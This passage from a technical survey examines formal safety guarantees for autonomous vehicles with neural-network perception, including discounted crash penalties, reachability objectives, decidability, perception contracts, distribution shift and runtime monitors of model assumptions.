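Making the penalty ten times higher moves the changeover by only about two seconds, because discounting shrinks future penalties exponentially. Raising the discount factor works better, but it slows the solver.

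*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses an equivalent description of discounting, in which rewards keep their full size but the run ends at a random time. With a discount factor of 0.7, the run ends after each step with probability 0.3, so it lasts 3.3 steps on average, or about one second. The chance that it continues to step 10 is less than 3 percent, so under this description it is reasonable for an optimiser to ignore a crash at that step.

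No finite crash penalty makes the worst-case policy always brake, even when no outcome is delayed. In the braking table, with a penalty of $C$ for a crash and 10 for needless braking, the policy keeps its speed with probability 10/($C$ + 10). This is 4.8 percent for a crash penalty of 200, 1 percent for 990 and 0.1 percent for 9,990. At the original penalty of 200, the policy gains only 0.48 over always braking by taking this risk.

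Discounting also changes which policy looks best at reaching a goal. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a discounted value for arriving at a safe set of states without failing on the way. The discount does not change whether this value is above zero, so the value still shows whether a policy can arrive safely at all, but earlier arrivals count for more. With a discount factor of 0.7, a policy that arrives at step 2 half the time and otherwise fails has a value of 0.245, while one that always arrives at step 10 has a value of 0.028.

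One possible fix is to replace the average with a measure of risk. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* that two policies with the same expected reward can carry very different risks. They study several alternatives, including *conditional value-at-risk*, which averages only the worst share of runs, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

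These measures use the discounted total of each run, so they also penalise late crashes less than early ones. Suppose policy A crashes once in every run, at step 5, while policy B crashes once at step 1 in 24 percent of runs and never in the rest. Both have an expected reward of −33.6. Although A crashes more often, it scores better on conditional value-at-risk, because its worst tenth of runs average −33.6 and B's average −140. A also scores better when the variance is subtracted, because all its runs have the same total.

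### What the published crossing bound certifies

For one starting point and a discount factor of 0.7, Yan and colleagues report a lower bound of 620.54 for the crossing. Their results suggest that the rewards include an extra 200 per step. If so, a vehicle that never crashes earns a discounted total of 666.67, and the expected discounted crash penalty is at most 666.67 − 620.54 = 46.13.

Markov's inequality turns this into a limit on the chance of a crash. Let $D$ be the discounted crash penalty of a run. If the vehicle enters the crash zone at any step up to $k$, then $D$ is at least 200 × 0.7ᵏ. Since $D$ is never negative,

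$$P(\text{crash by step } k) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[D]}{200 \times 0.7^k} \;\le\; \frac{0.231}{0.7^k}.$$

| Step | Approximate time | Highest crash probability the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 23% |
| 1 | 0.3 s | 33% |
| 2 | 0.6 s | 47% |
| 3 | 0.9 s | 67% |
| 4 | 1.2 s | 96% |
| 5 and later | 1.5 s | 100% |

The entry for step 0 is useless because the modeller already knows whether the starting state is in the crash zone. From step 5 onward, the bound gives no information, because a policy that crashed once in every run, at step 5, would have an expected penalty of 33.6 and would comfortably satisfy the published bound.

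The other two crossing results give weaker guarantees. With two starting points, the expected penalty can be as high as 140.33, which allows a 70 percent chance of a crash at step 0. With one starting point and a discount factor of 0.8, it can be as high as 194.08, which allows a 97 percent chance. Alternatively, either bound allows a certain crash at step 1 or later.

These percentages describe what the bound proves, and the computed policy may be much safer. If a crash is avoidable from the chosen start, as Yan and colleagues intended, the true worst-case value is 666.67, and the gap of 46.13 exists only because the computation is unfinished. The model also counts some harmless situations as crashes. Its crash zone depends on the pedestrian's position but not the vehicle's speed, so a vehicle that has stopped 2 m short of a crossing pedestrian still incurs the penalty.

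A useful certificate would need a much tighter bound. To limit the chance of a crash within ten steps to 1 percent, the expected penalty must be at most 0.01 × 200 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.056, about 800 times smaller than the published gap. For a risk limit of δ over $k$ steps, the permitted penalty as a share of the largest possible loss is

$$\delta\,(1-\beta)\,\beta^k.$$

This share is largest when β = $k$/($k$ + 1). For ten steps, that is about 0.91, and the share is 0.035 percent. It is below 0.01 percent at both 0.7 and 0.99. A low discount factor gives later crashes too little weight, and a high one makes the largest possible loss so big that a small relative error can be as large as the loss from a crash.

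The same product appears in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which uses discounted constraints to keep a learning machine inside a safe set up to a chosen horizon. Its result assumes that some available policy has a failure probability no greater than this product. For a 1 percent limit over ten steps at a discount factor of 0.7, that policy can fail at most about once in 12,000 runs.

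### A simulated crash does not prove that crashes are unavoidable

Yan and colleagues report that, for the starting point with late detection, they were "unable to synthesise" a policy that is always safe. They show two simulations of the same policy from this starting point, against a pedestrian who moves steadily across the road. The pedestrian's moves are fixed and the vehicle's random choices are the only source of chance in the model, so any difference between the two simulations must come from those choices.

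A single crash shows that this policy is not always safe, but another policy might be, and the solver may have stopped too early to find it. Proving that no policy is always safe requires an upper bound below 666.67 on the shifted scale, because the worst-case value would be 666.67 if a policy without crashes existed. The published upper bounds for the crossing never fell below their maximum, so they do not rule out an always-safe policy.

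An upper bound below the maximum would also give a minimum crash probability in the worst case. A run with a crash loses at most 666.67, so the crash probability is at least the expected penalty divided by 666.67. An upper bound of 660, for instance, would mean that for every policy there is some pedestrian who makes it crash in at least about 1 percent of runs. This conclusion also holds for late crashes, because discounting only makes the loss per crash smaller.

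The belief supports of view three offer another way to settle the question. From one starting point, the pedestrian can reach only finitely many positions within a limited number of steps. An exhaustive search over the sets of possible positions, which requires no rewards, would either find a policy that avoids every crash for that many steps or prove that none exists.

### An objective, a threshold and a check

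A guarantee about crashes needs a different objective. Each run scores 1 if it ever enters the crash zone and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and the machine minimises the expected score against the worst opponent. The expected score is the probability of a crash, so an upper bound on it limits the risk of a crash. Computer scientists call this a *reachability objective* because the score depends only on whether the run reaches a given set of states.

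*Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) adapts the kind of search behind NS-HSVI to such objectives, computing lower and upper bounds on the best probability of reaching a goal. Without a discount, the upper bound can get stuck. Suppose a vehicle at a junction can go, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or wait, which leaves it in the same state. If the upper bound starts at 1, each update takes the larger of 0.9 and the current bound, so it stays at 1. If waiting multiplied the value by 0.7, one update would lower the bound to 0.9. In addition to its local updates, the algorithm therefore periodically runs exact value iteration on the part of the problem it has explored. It handles POMDPs, so using it at the crossing would require probabilities for the pedestrian's behaviour.

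The designer then has to choose a threshold for the probability of a crash over a stated period. A vehicle with a crash probability of 0.1 percent per encounter has a 63 percent chance of at least one crash in 1,000 independent encounters. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* proves a stronger result for POMDPs with finitely many states. A machine has a positive chance of never crashing on an endless run only if it can reach a state from which it could avoid crashes with certainty. Otherwise every stretch of $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of states, carries at least some fixed positive chance of a crash, and the chance of surviving all of them falls to zero. For a vehicle that keeps driving, meeting a threshold for the chance of ever crashing is therefore either close to proving complete safety or impossible.

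The last requirement is to check the policy that the machine will actually run. This is far easier than finding the best policy. Suppose the policy has a finite memory, with content $m$, and takes action $a_1$ with probability $\sigma(a_1 \mid m)$. The opponent knows both $m$ and the true state $s$, so it faces an ordinary decision problem with nothing hidden. Its highest probability of causing a crash within $k$ steps is

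$$W_k(m,s) = \max_{a_2} \sum_{a_1} \sigma(a_1 \mid m) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_1,a_2)\, W_{k-1}(m',s'),$$

where $m'$ is the memory after the action and the new observation. In the crash zone $W$ equals 1 for every $k$, and elsewhere $W_0$ equals 0. *Qualitative Analysis* notes that one can compute such probabilities in polynomial time when nothing is hidden. However, it also proves that a policy may need a memory exponentially larger than the model to be safe with certainty, so the table of memory contents and states can be very large.

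The online policy of Yan and colleagues computes a new belief and new minimum rewards at every step, so it has no fixed list of memory contents. But an encounter at the crossing is short. A vehicle that holds 18 km/h covers the modelled 10 m in under seven steps. Each step has at most three vehicle actions and two pedestrian moves, so seven steps from one starting point produce at most about 280,000 runs, which require solving at most about 56,000 linear programs. An engineer could run the real controller on all of them and measure its worst crash probability directly, including the effects of rounding and early stopping, instead of inferring it from a discounted reward.

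### What an algorithm can decide

Some questions about the best policy are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every model, however long it runs. The following results are for one-sided games with finitely many states.

| Question | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Can the machine avoid every crash? | yes, in exponential time |
| Can it reach its goal with probability 1? | yes, in exponential time |
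| Can it keep the crash probability below 1% for 20 steps? | yes |
| Can it reach its goal with probability at least 99%, with no time limit? | no |
| Is the worst-case discounted value above a given number? | no, but an algorithm can approximate the value as closely as wanted |

*Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012) answers the questions of certain safety and almost-sure arrival, with the same exponential-time result for one-sided games as for POMDPs. Latha and colleagues cover totals over a fixed number of steps, including the probability of a crash within those steps. They prove that such questions are decidable but at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory (PSPACE-hard). They also prove the results for discounted rewards.

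Exact probability questions over endless runs are undecidable even in POMDPs, as noted under view three, so they are undecidable in one-sided games too. According to *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020), no algorithm can even approximate the best probability of reaching a goal in every POMDP. Heuristic search still gives correct bounds for such models, but the bounds are not guaranteed to meet.

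Surprisingly, an algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches the goal with probability exactly 1 (almost-sure arrival), even though this is also a threshold question. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs* reports that no algorithm can always decide whether policies exist that come arbitrarily close to 1. The two questions differ. Suppose a cyclist stands still at L or R, and a noisy sensor reports the correct side 80 percent of the time, independently at each look. By taking more looks before it dodges, the vehicle can bring its chance of choosing the correct dodge arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy that eventually dodges makes it exactly 1.

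Limiting the controller can make a question decidable. For example, a vehicle might be allowed to leave its lane a few times but required to eventually stay in it forever. No algorithm can decide in general whether some policy achieves this with probability 1. However, *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) shows that an algorithm can decide it in exponential time if the policy is limited to finite memory, as every real controller is.

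In practice, undecidability matters less for the crossing than the size of the problem. An encounter ends within seconds, so a designer can fix the number of steps, which makes the question decidable.

### Reward within a limit on crashes

A designer who wants both progress and safety can maximise reward among the policies that respect a risk limit:

$$\max_{\sigma} \; \mathbb{E}^{\sigma}[Y] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P^{\sigma}(\text{crash within } T \text{ steps}) \le \delta.$$

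*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) distinguishes this probabilistic constraint from the more common cumulative one, which limits the expected total of a safety cost. It notes that a suitable cumulative constraint can imply a probabilistic one but that the two are not equivalent.

Requiring the vehicle to spend 99 percent of its time outside the crash zone is too weak. In runs of 100 steps, a policy that spends exactly one step in the zone in every run meets the requirement but always crashes. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that dividing the 1 percent allowance by the number of steps is enough. If the vehicle is outside the zone at least 99.99 percent of the time on average, the expected number of steps in the zone is at most 0.01, so the chance of even one is at most 1 percent. This stricter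 requirement can reject good policies. A policy that crashes in 0.5 percent of runs and stays in the zone for five steps each time is within the 1 percent limit on crashes, but its expected number of steps in the zone is 0.025, above the 0.01 allowed.

Solving a constrained problem often means finding the right penalty weight automatically. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* adds a bonus λ, the constraint's multiplier, to the reward for every safe step. The designer chooses an acceptable risk instead of a crash penalty. In the braking table, a 1 percent limit has the same effect as raising the penalty from 200 to 990.

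A learning machine can also violate the constraint while it is still training. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts out safe never exceeds the limit by much during training. How much it can exceed the limit depends on the bias of the estimates and on sampling error. By their formula, keeping the sampling error of the crash probability within one percentage point at 99 percent confidence takes about 120,000 simulated runs for every policy update, and estimating the direction of the update can take more. They also trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone that worked on the hardware without further training, but they acknowledge that this implementation doesn't meet some of the theory's assumptions.

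All these methods learn in an environment with fixed probabilities and no opponent. In a game, the risk limit has to hold against the opponent who causes the most crashes, and the reward guarantee has to hold against the opponent who reduces the reward most. These can be different opponents. In the braking table, the pedestrian who crosses determines the crash probability, while the one who stays back causes the loss from needless braking.

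A constrained optimiser uses its full allowance whenever doing so earns any reward. With a 1 percent limit in the braking table, it keeps its speed exactly 1 percent of the time. A *lexicographic* objective avoids this by ranking policies on the most important goal first and using the next goal only to break ties. With safety first, the vehicle always brakes. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) defines such rankings for games with several goals, each of which is to reach or avoid certain states.

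The order of the goals can determine which policy is chosen. Suppose one policy never crashes but arrives only 60 percent of the time, and another crashes once in 1,000 journeys and otherwise arrives. Putting safety first selects the policy that never crashes, and would still do so if the other crashed only once in a billion journeys. This is the freezing robot problem again. A designer can avoid it by treating all policies below some risk limit as equally safe, which brings back the constrained problem.

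In a state where no policy is completely safe, the shields of Carr and colleagues cannot rank actions, but a lexicographic objective still selects the policy with the lowest crash probability. If the machine observes only percepts, finding that policy requires computing the highest achievable safety probability, so the designer again has to limit the number of steps to guarantee an answer.

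## Does the modelled perception function match the deployed one?

The four views represent perception as a fixed network, a perturbation set, an error bound or a table of error rates. Each result applies only if the deployed system matches its model. If it doesn't, the machine can crash more often than calculated.

### What the game takes as given

The game of Yan and colleagues fixes four things that a real crossing can change.

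| What the game fixes | At the modelled crossing | A possible departure |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | the same two positions always produce the same label | fog or low sun changes the label |
| **Dynamics** | the brakes act at once | the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond |
| **Starting belief** | one or two exact positions | the pedestrian starts somewhere else |
| **Opponent's actions** | run towards the road or back from it | the pedestrian stops in the lane |

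A changed label does more harm here than an ordinary network mistake, because the belief update already accounts for ordinary mistakes. The update rules out every state that does not fit the label, so a single label changed by fog can remove the true state from the belief and void the guarantee. If the label is impossible at every position on the list, the update divides zero by zero and produces no new belief.

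Slow brakes can cause a crash even if every label is right. In the report's first example, a 0.3-second brake delay has the same effect as one wrong label, and the vehicle stops inside the crash zone.

The starting belief has to come from outside the modelled perception, because three labels cannot give a position in metres. Yan and colleagues take this belief as given. A real vehicle would need another sensor to supply it, and that sensor's errors are not part of the game.

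The modelled pedestrian also cannot stand still. Each move covers more than a metre and the crash zone is half a metre wide, so the pedestrian never spends two steps in a row inside it. None of the opponent's policies therefore represents someone who stumbles and stays in the lane.

A modeller can fix some of these mismatches within the same theory. They can add a variable for fog, controlled by chance or by the opponent, to the environment state, so that the label is a fixed function of the larger state. They can also add standing still to the list of actions. But the modeller has to anticipate the need for each addition, and each one further slows an already slow computation.

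### Two positions instead of an image

Yan and colleagues used the simplest version of a published intention model. Its input is the corner positions of two boxes drawn around the pedestrian at successive steps. A deployed vehicle would need another network to find the pedestrian in the camera image and draw those boxes, and in the game they assume this stage makes no errors.

Small detection errors can reverse the apparent direction of movement. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the road at 1.5 m/s and is 3 m to the side, then 2.55 m. If the detector places the first box 0.25 m too close and the second 0.25 m too far away, the intention network receives 2.75 m and 2.80 m. The pedestrian now appears to be moving away, and the network generally labels such pairs "unlikely". If a parked van hides the pedestrian, the detector produces no boxes, and the network has no label for that case.

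The positions also leave out useful information, such as whether the pedestrian is looking at the vehicle. A network that uses the whole image might predict better than the modelled one, but the published bounds would not apply to it because it would be a different perception function with different preimages.

Modelling the images directly is much harder. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that there is no established way to describe mathematically the range of images a system might encounter in the real world. Computation is also a problem. Dividing two state variables into 128 intervals each gives 16,384 cells, while dividing each of 128 pixels into two intervals gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ cells.

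### A second network in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a network that produces images. Their example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. They took 10,000 pictures in a flight simulator, all along the same 200 m of runway, and shrank them to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They then trained a *generative adversarial network* on these pictures. In such a network, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from the originals.

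The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two *latent variables*. These are numbers that stand for whatever else changes the picture, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Katz and colleagues connected the generator to the control network, which gave them one network from four numbers to a steering angle. The proof then works like this:

1. They divide the positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
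2. For each cell, verification software finds the smallest and largest steering angle that the combined network can command, over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values.
3. The equations of motion give every cell that the aircraft could enter next.
4. A cell is safe if no sequence of such moves leads off the runway.

Step 2 covers every latent value each time, so the latent variables can change in any way from one moment to the next. The proof therefore holds even against an opponent who picks the worst image the generator can produce.

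Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts with a heading within 10 degrees of straight, it also reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

The evidence that the generator can produce the images a camera would take comes from testing. Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one, and even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the runway's edge line. But the proof does not cover images that differ even slightly from the generated ones, and the control network might respond differently to them. Allowing small pixel changes around every generated image would help, but Katz and colleagues leave this to future work, along with other weather and times of day. They also measured the distances on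 the generator's training images, so the results are weak evidence about any other stretch of runway.

They saw in early results that extreme latent values often produced images with artefacts, so they narrowed each latent variable's range from ±1 to ±0.8. This excludes 36 percent of the latent combinations from the proof. They report that the narrower range did not significantly worsen the match with the training images.

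The generated image does not have to match the real one in every pixel. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) requires only that the controller respond to both in nearly the same way. The taxiing aircraft, for example, computes its steering angle from the network's estimates of position and heading as

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta.$$

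If a generated image raises the position estimate by 0.44 m and lowers the heading estimate by 0.74 degrees, the two changes cancel and the aircraft steers as before.

A generator without latent variables produces a single image for each state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) argues that this omits the environmental variation that makes the problem hard. Its verifier uses a generator that includes this variation and reaches a definite answer for over 80 percent of the state space on a colour-image benchmark. The paper adds that the guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the sensor model is faithful.

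*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also tested its controllers on physical lane following. It reports considerably better safety than earlier vision-based methods. The physical runs are evidence that the results transfer to a real camera, but the formal guarantee still depends on the generated images.

### Contracts fitted to data

Perception contracts bound the module's reports directly, for every value of chosen environment variables such as fog, rain and light, so they do not need generated images. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra rely on domain experts to name the factors that matter. The contract gives no guarantee for factors the experts leave out, such as a dirty lens.

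An engineer can prove that a contract is tight enough to keep the vehicle safe, but Miao and colleagues note that earlier work checked only on data whether perception conforms to the contract. They use a cruise-control experiment to test what happens when conformance is imperfect.

The 54 scenarios, built in the driving simulator CARLA, combined three roads (a left curve, a right curve and a straight lane), six weather settings and three steering methods. Five of the weather settings were deliberately extreme mixtures of fog and rain, and the sixth was clear. The car had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle without hitting it. One network, YOLO, detected the vehicle ahead, and another, LaneNet, detected the lane.

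All 45 runs in fog and rain ended in a collision or outside the lane; these are the unsafe runs mentioned under view three. The nine runs in clear weather were safe. Since the weather was chosen to be difficult, 45 out of 54 is not an estimate of how often such networks fail on real roads.

To learn which true states could produce each report, Miao and colleagues ran a safe controller for three hours across 20 weather settings and recorded about 5,000 pairs of true and perceived values. They then trained a *Bayesian neural network* on these pairs. Its weights are random, so repeated queries with the same report return different candidate states, and the controller acts on the riskiest one.

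Sampling more candidates widens the set. If the Bayesian network's distribution were exactly right, the smallest and largest of 20 samples would enclose the true value of one variable about 90 percent of the time, and 200 samples would do so 99 percent of the time. No finite number of samples reaches the 100 percent that the safety theorem requires, and a wider set makes the car more cautious.

The 33 runs that the correction made safe took an average of 2.8 percent longer than runs with perfect perception. Even in clear weather, where the networks were already safe, the corrected runs took about 2.6 percent longer.

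From the logs, Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to true states that fell outside the candidate set. Their results also show a large difference between the steering methods:

| Steering method | Unsafe without correction | Unsafe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Pure Pursuit** | 15 | 9 |
| **Stanley** | 15 | 3 |
| **Simplified kinematic** | 15 | 0 |

The kinematic method was safe on the same roads and in the same weather where the others failed, so missing the true state is probably not enough to cause a violation. The controller also affects which states the car gets into and how much harm an error does in them.

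On test data, the candidate set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. If misses were independent, a run with 50 reports would have only a 1 percent chance of having no misses. Real misses probably come in clusters, but some of the 33 successful runs may well have included them, in which case the theorem would not explain why those runs were safe.

### Taking the model to a new place

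A model fitted to data can also become wrong when conditions change, a problem called *distribution shift*. *Refining Perception Contracts* lists detecting and adapting to such shifts among the problems it leaves open.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) compute one number for safety within the model and another for confidence that the model fits a new environment. They use training data to compute a range for each transition probability, and a model checker finds the highest probability of failure that these ranges allow. They then collect data in the new environment and compute the probability that its true transition probabilities lie within those ranges.

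The car from view four crashes only after two missed detections in a row. If its miss rate is between 0 and 5 percent, based on the training data, and misses are independent, the car's crash probability is at most 0.25 percent. In a new town, engineers record 100 looks at pedestrians. They begin by treating all miss rates as equally probable.

| Misses in 100 looks | Probability that the miss rate is within the old range |
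|---|---|
| **2** | 89% |
| **10** | 1% |

The bound of 0.25 percent is the same in both rows, but with ten misses there is almost no reason to rely on it. Even with two misses, the 11 percent chance that the model does not fit is a much larger source of doubt than the crash probability under the model. More data would reduce that doubt.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic navigation task and on a simulated car that estimates its position from images. They report that it reliably distinguished familiar environments from shifted ones. The method needs data from the new environment before its guarantee can apply there, so it does not help when the environment changes during a journey.

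### Can a proof about a model bound real risk?

Formal verification proves that a system has a given property in a given environment. Wing explains in *Trustworthy AI* (2020) that engineers write the environment down to make their assumptions explicit. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry list modelling the environment and writing the specification among the five main challenges in verifying AI in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

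Nobody can define in terms of pixels which images contain a pedestrian, and a designer may not know how many people will be at a crossing, let alone what they intend. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit from Seshia's group, calls a formal specification of such perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The toolkit instead checks a requirement on the whole system, such as not hitting anyone, while varying meaningful features of the scene. This removes the need to define a pedestrian in pixels, but the scenes still have to come from a model.

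In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues, including Seshia and Wing, argue for pursuing guarantees despite these difficulties. They define a guaranteed safe system by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of including too much where feasible. It need not be complete, so a model for avoiding collisions can ignore the colour of a pedestrian's coat unless the colour affects the camera.

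The main objection is based on that exception. A modeller can easily double the pedestrian's top speed to be cautious, but cannot widen the model to include a cause of error that nobody has thought of.

One reply is that a cautious model can cover the effects of an unknown cause. If the analysis lets perception be arbitrarily wrong, as in view two, it covers fog, stickers and software faults without listing them. Even then, the vehicle in the cyclist example can avoid a collision by slowing down. But this does not work for the dynamics, because no policy is safe with arbitrarily bad brakes.

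For a contract, a simple inequality separates the part of the risk that a proof can settle from the part that needs measurement. Let δ be the proved limit on the probability of a crash in a run that conforms to the contract throughout, and let η be the probability that a run breaks it. Then

$$P(\text{crash}) \le \delta + \eta.$$

The contracts of view three make δ zero, so the bound on real risk is η, which has to be estimated by testing. If 3,000 independent runs all conform, we can be 95 percent confident only that η is below about 0.1 percent. A sceptic can fairly conclude that the proof has not removed the need for large amounts of road data. Supporters of the proof can answer that engineers can count broken contracts one component at a time, without waiting for crashes.

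In the cruise-control experiment, the measured part dominates. Because 8.8 percent of reports broke the assumption, the inequality gives no useful limit on the risk. The theory still helped in designing a correction that worked in most of the runs.

### Checking the assumptions during operation

A machine may be able to detect that an assumption has failed even if nobody could prove the assumption in advance. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) describes a monitor that bets against the model. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new observation, at odds that keep its expected wealth from growing under any probabilities the model allows. A monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

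In their example, an agent moves left or right along a row of cells, and the model allows each intended move to succeed with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. In reality, a wind raises the probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. One fair bet on moves to the right multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. Even at the highest success rate in the model, its average multiplier is

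$$0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995.$$

In the wind, repeated bets increase the wealth by about 4.6 percent per move in the long run, so it reaches 20 after roughly 67 moves to the right. A monitor that ignored direction could miss the wind, because with equal numbers of moves each way, the overall success rate is 0.75, the middle of the model's range.

Kurečka and colleagues point out similar blind spots in earlier monitors that reduce each step to a single score. Other monitors estimate every transition separately and need many visits to each state. The monitor designed by Kurečka and colleagues bets using features the engineer chooses, such as the agent's coordinates. In tests on 925 cases from 23 environments, it detected mismatches faster than existing monitors and missed fewer of them.

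A vehicle at a crossing has less information, because its monitor receives the network's labels and not the truth. If fog makes the network label every pedestrian "unlikely", the record looks like one from a street where nobody wants to cross. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states more generally that a monitor is valid only if the representations that turn physical states into symbols are correct. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that writing specifications over learned representations is still an open challenge, and proposes a new method.

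Monitoring becomes harder still as a guarantee assumes less about how the pedestrian moves, because less evidence can then reveal that its model of perception is wrong. If the pedestrian can move freely and the game starts from one known position, every sequence of labels that the model allows is certain under some sequence of moves, so a fair bet cannot increase the monitor's wealth on any allowed sequence. The monitor can then raise an alarm only when it receives a label that no pedestrian move could have produced.

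An alarm must also come early enough to act on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify a response and a deadline for every monitored assumption, and warns that monitors can fail because of stale information or wrong thresholds. At 18 km/h with a pedestrian 8 m ahead, the vehicle must start braking within 0.27 seconds to stop outside the crash zone. That is less than one time step of the model, so a monitor that needs dozens of observations cannot prevent that crash, though it can make the vehicle slow down before the next crossing.
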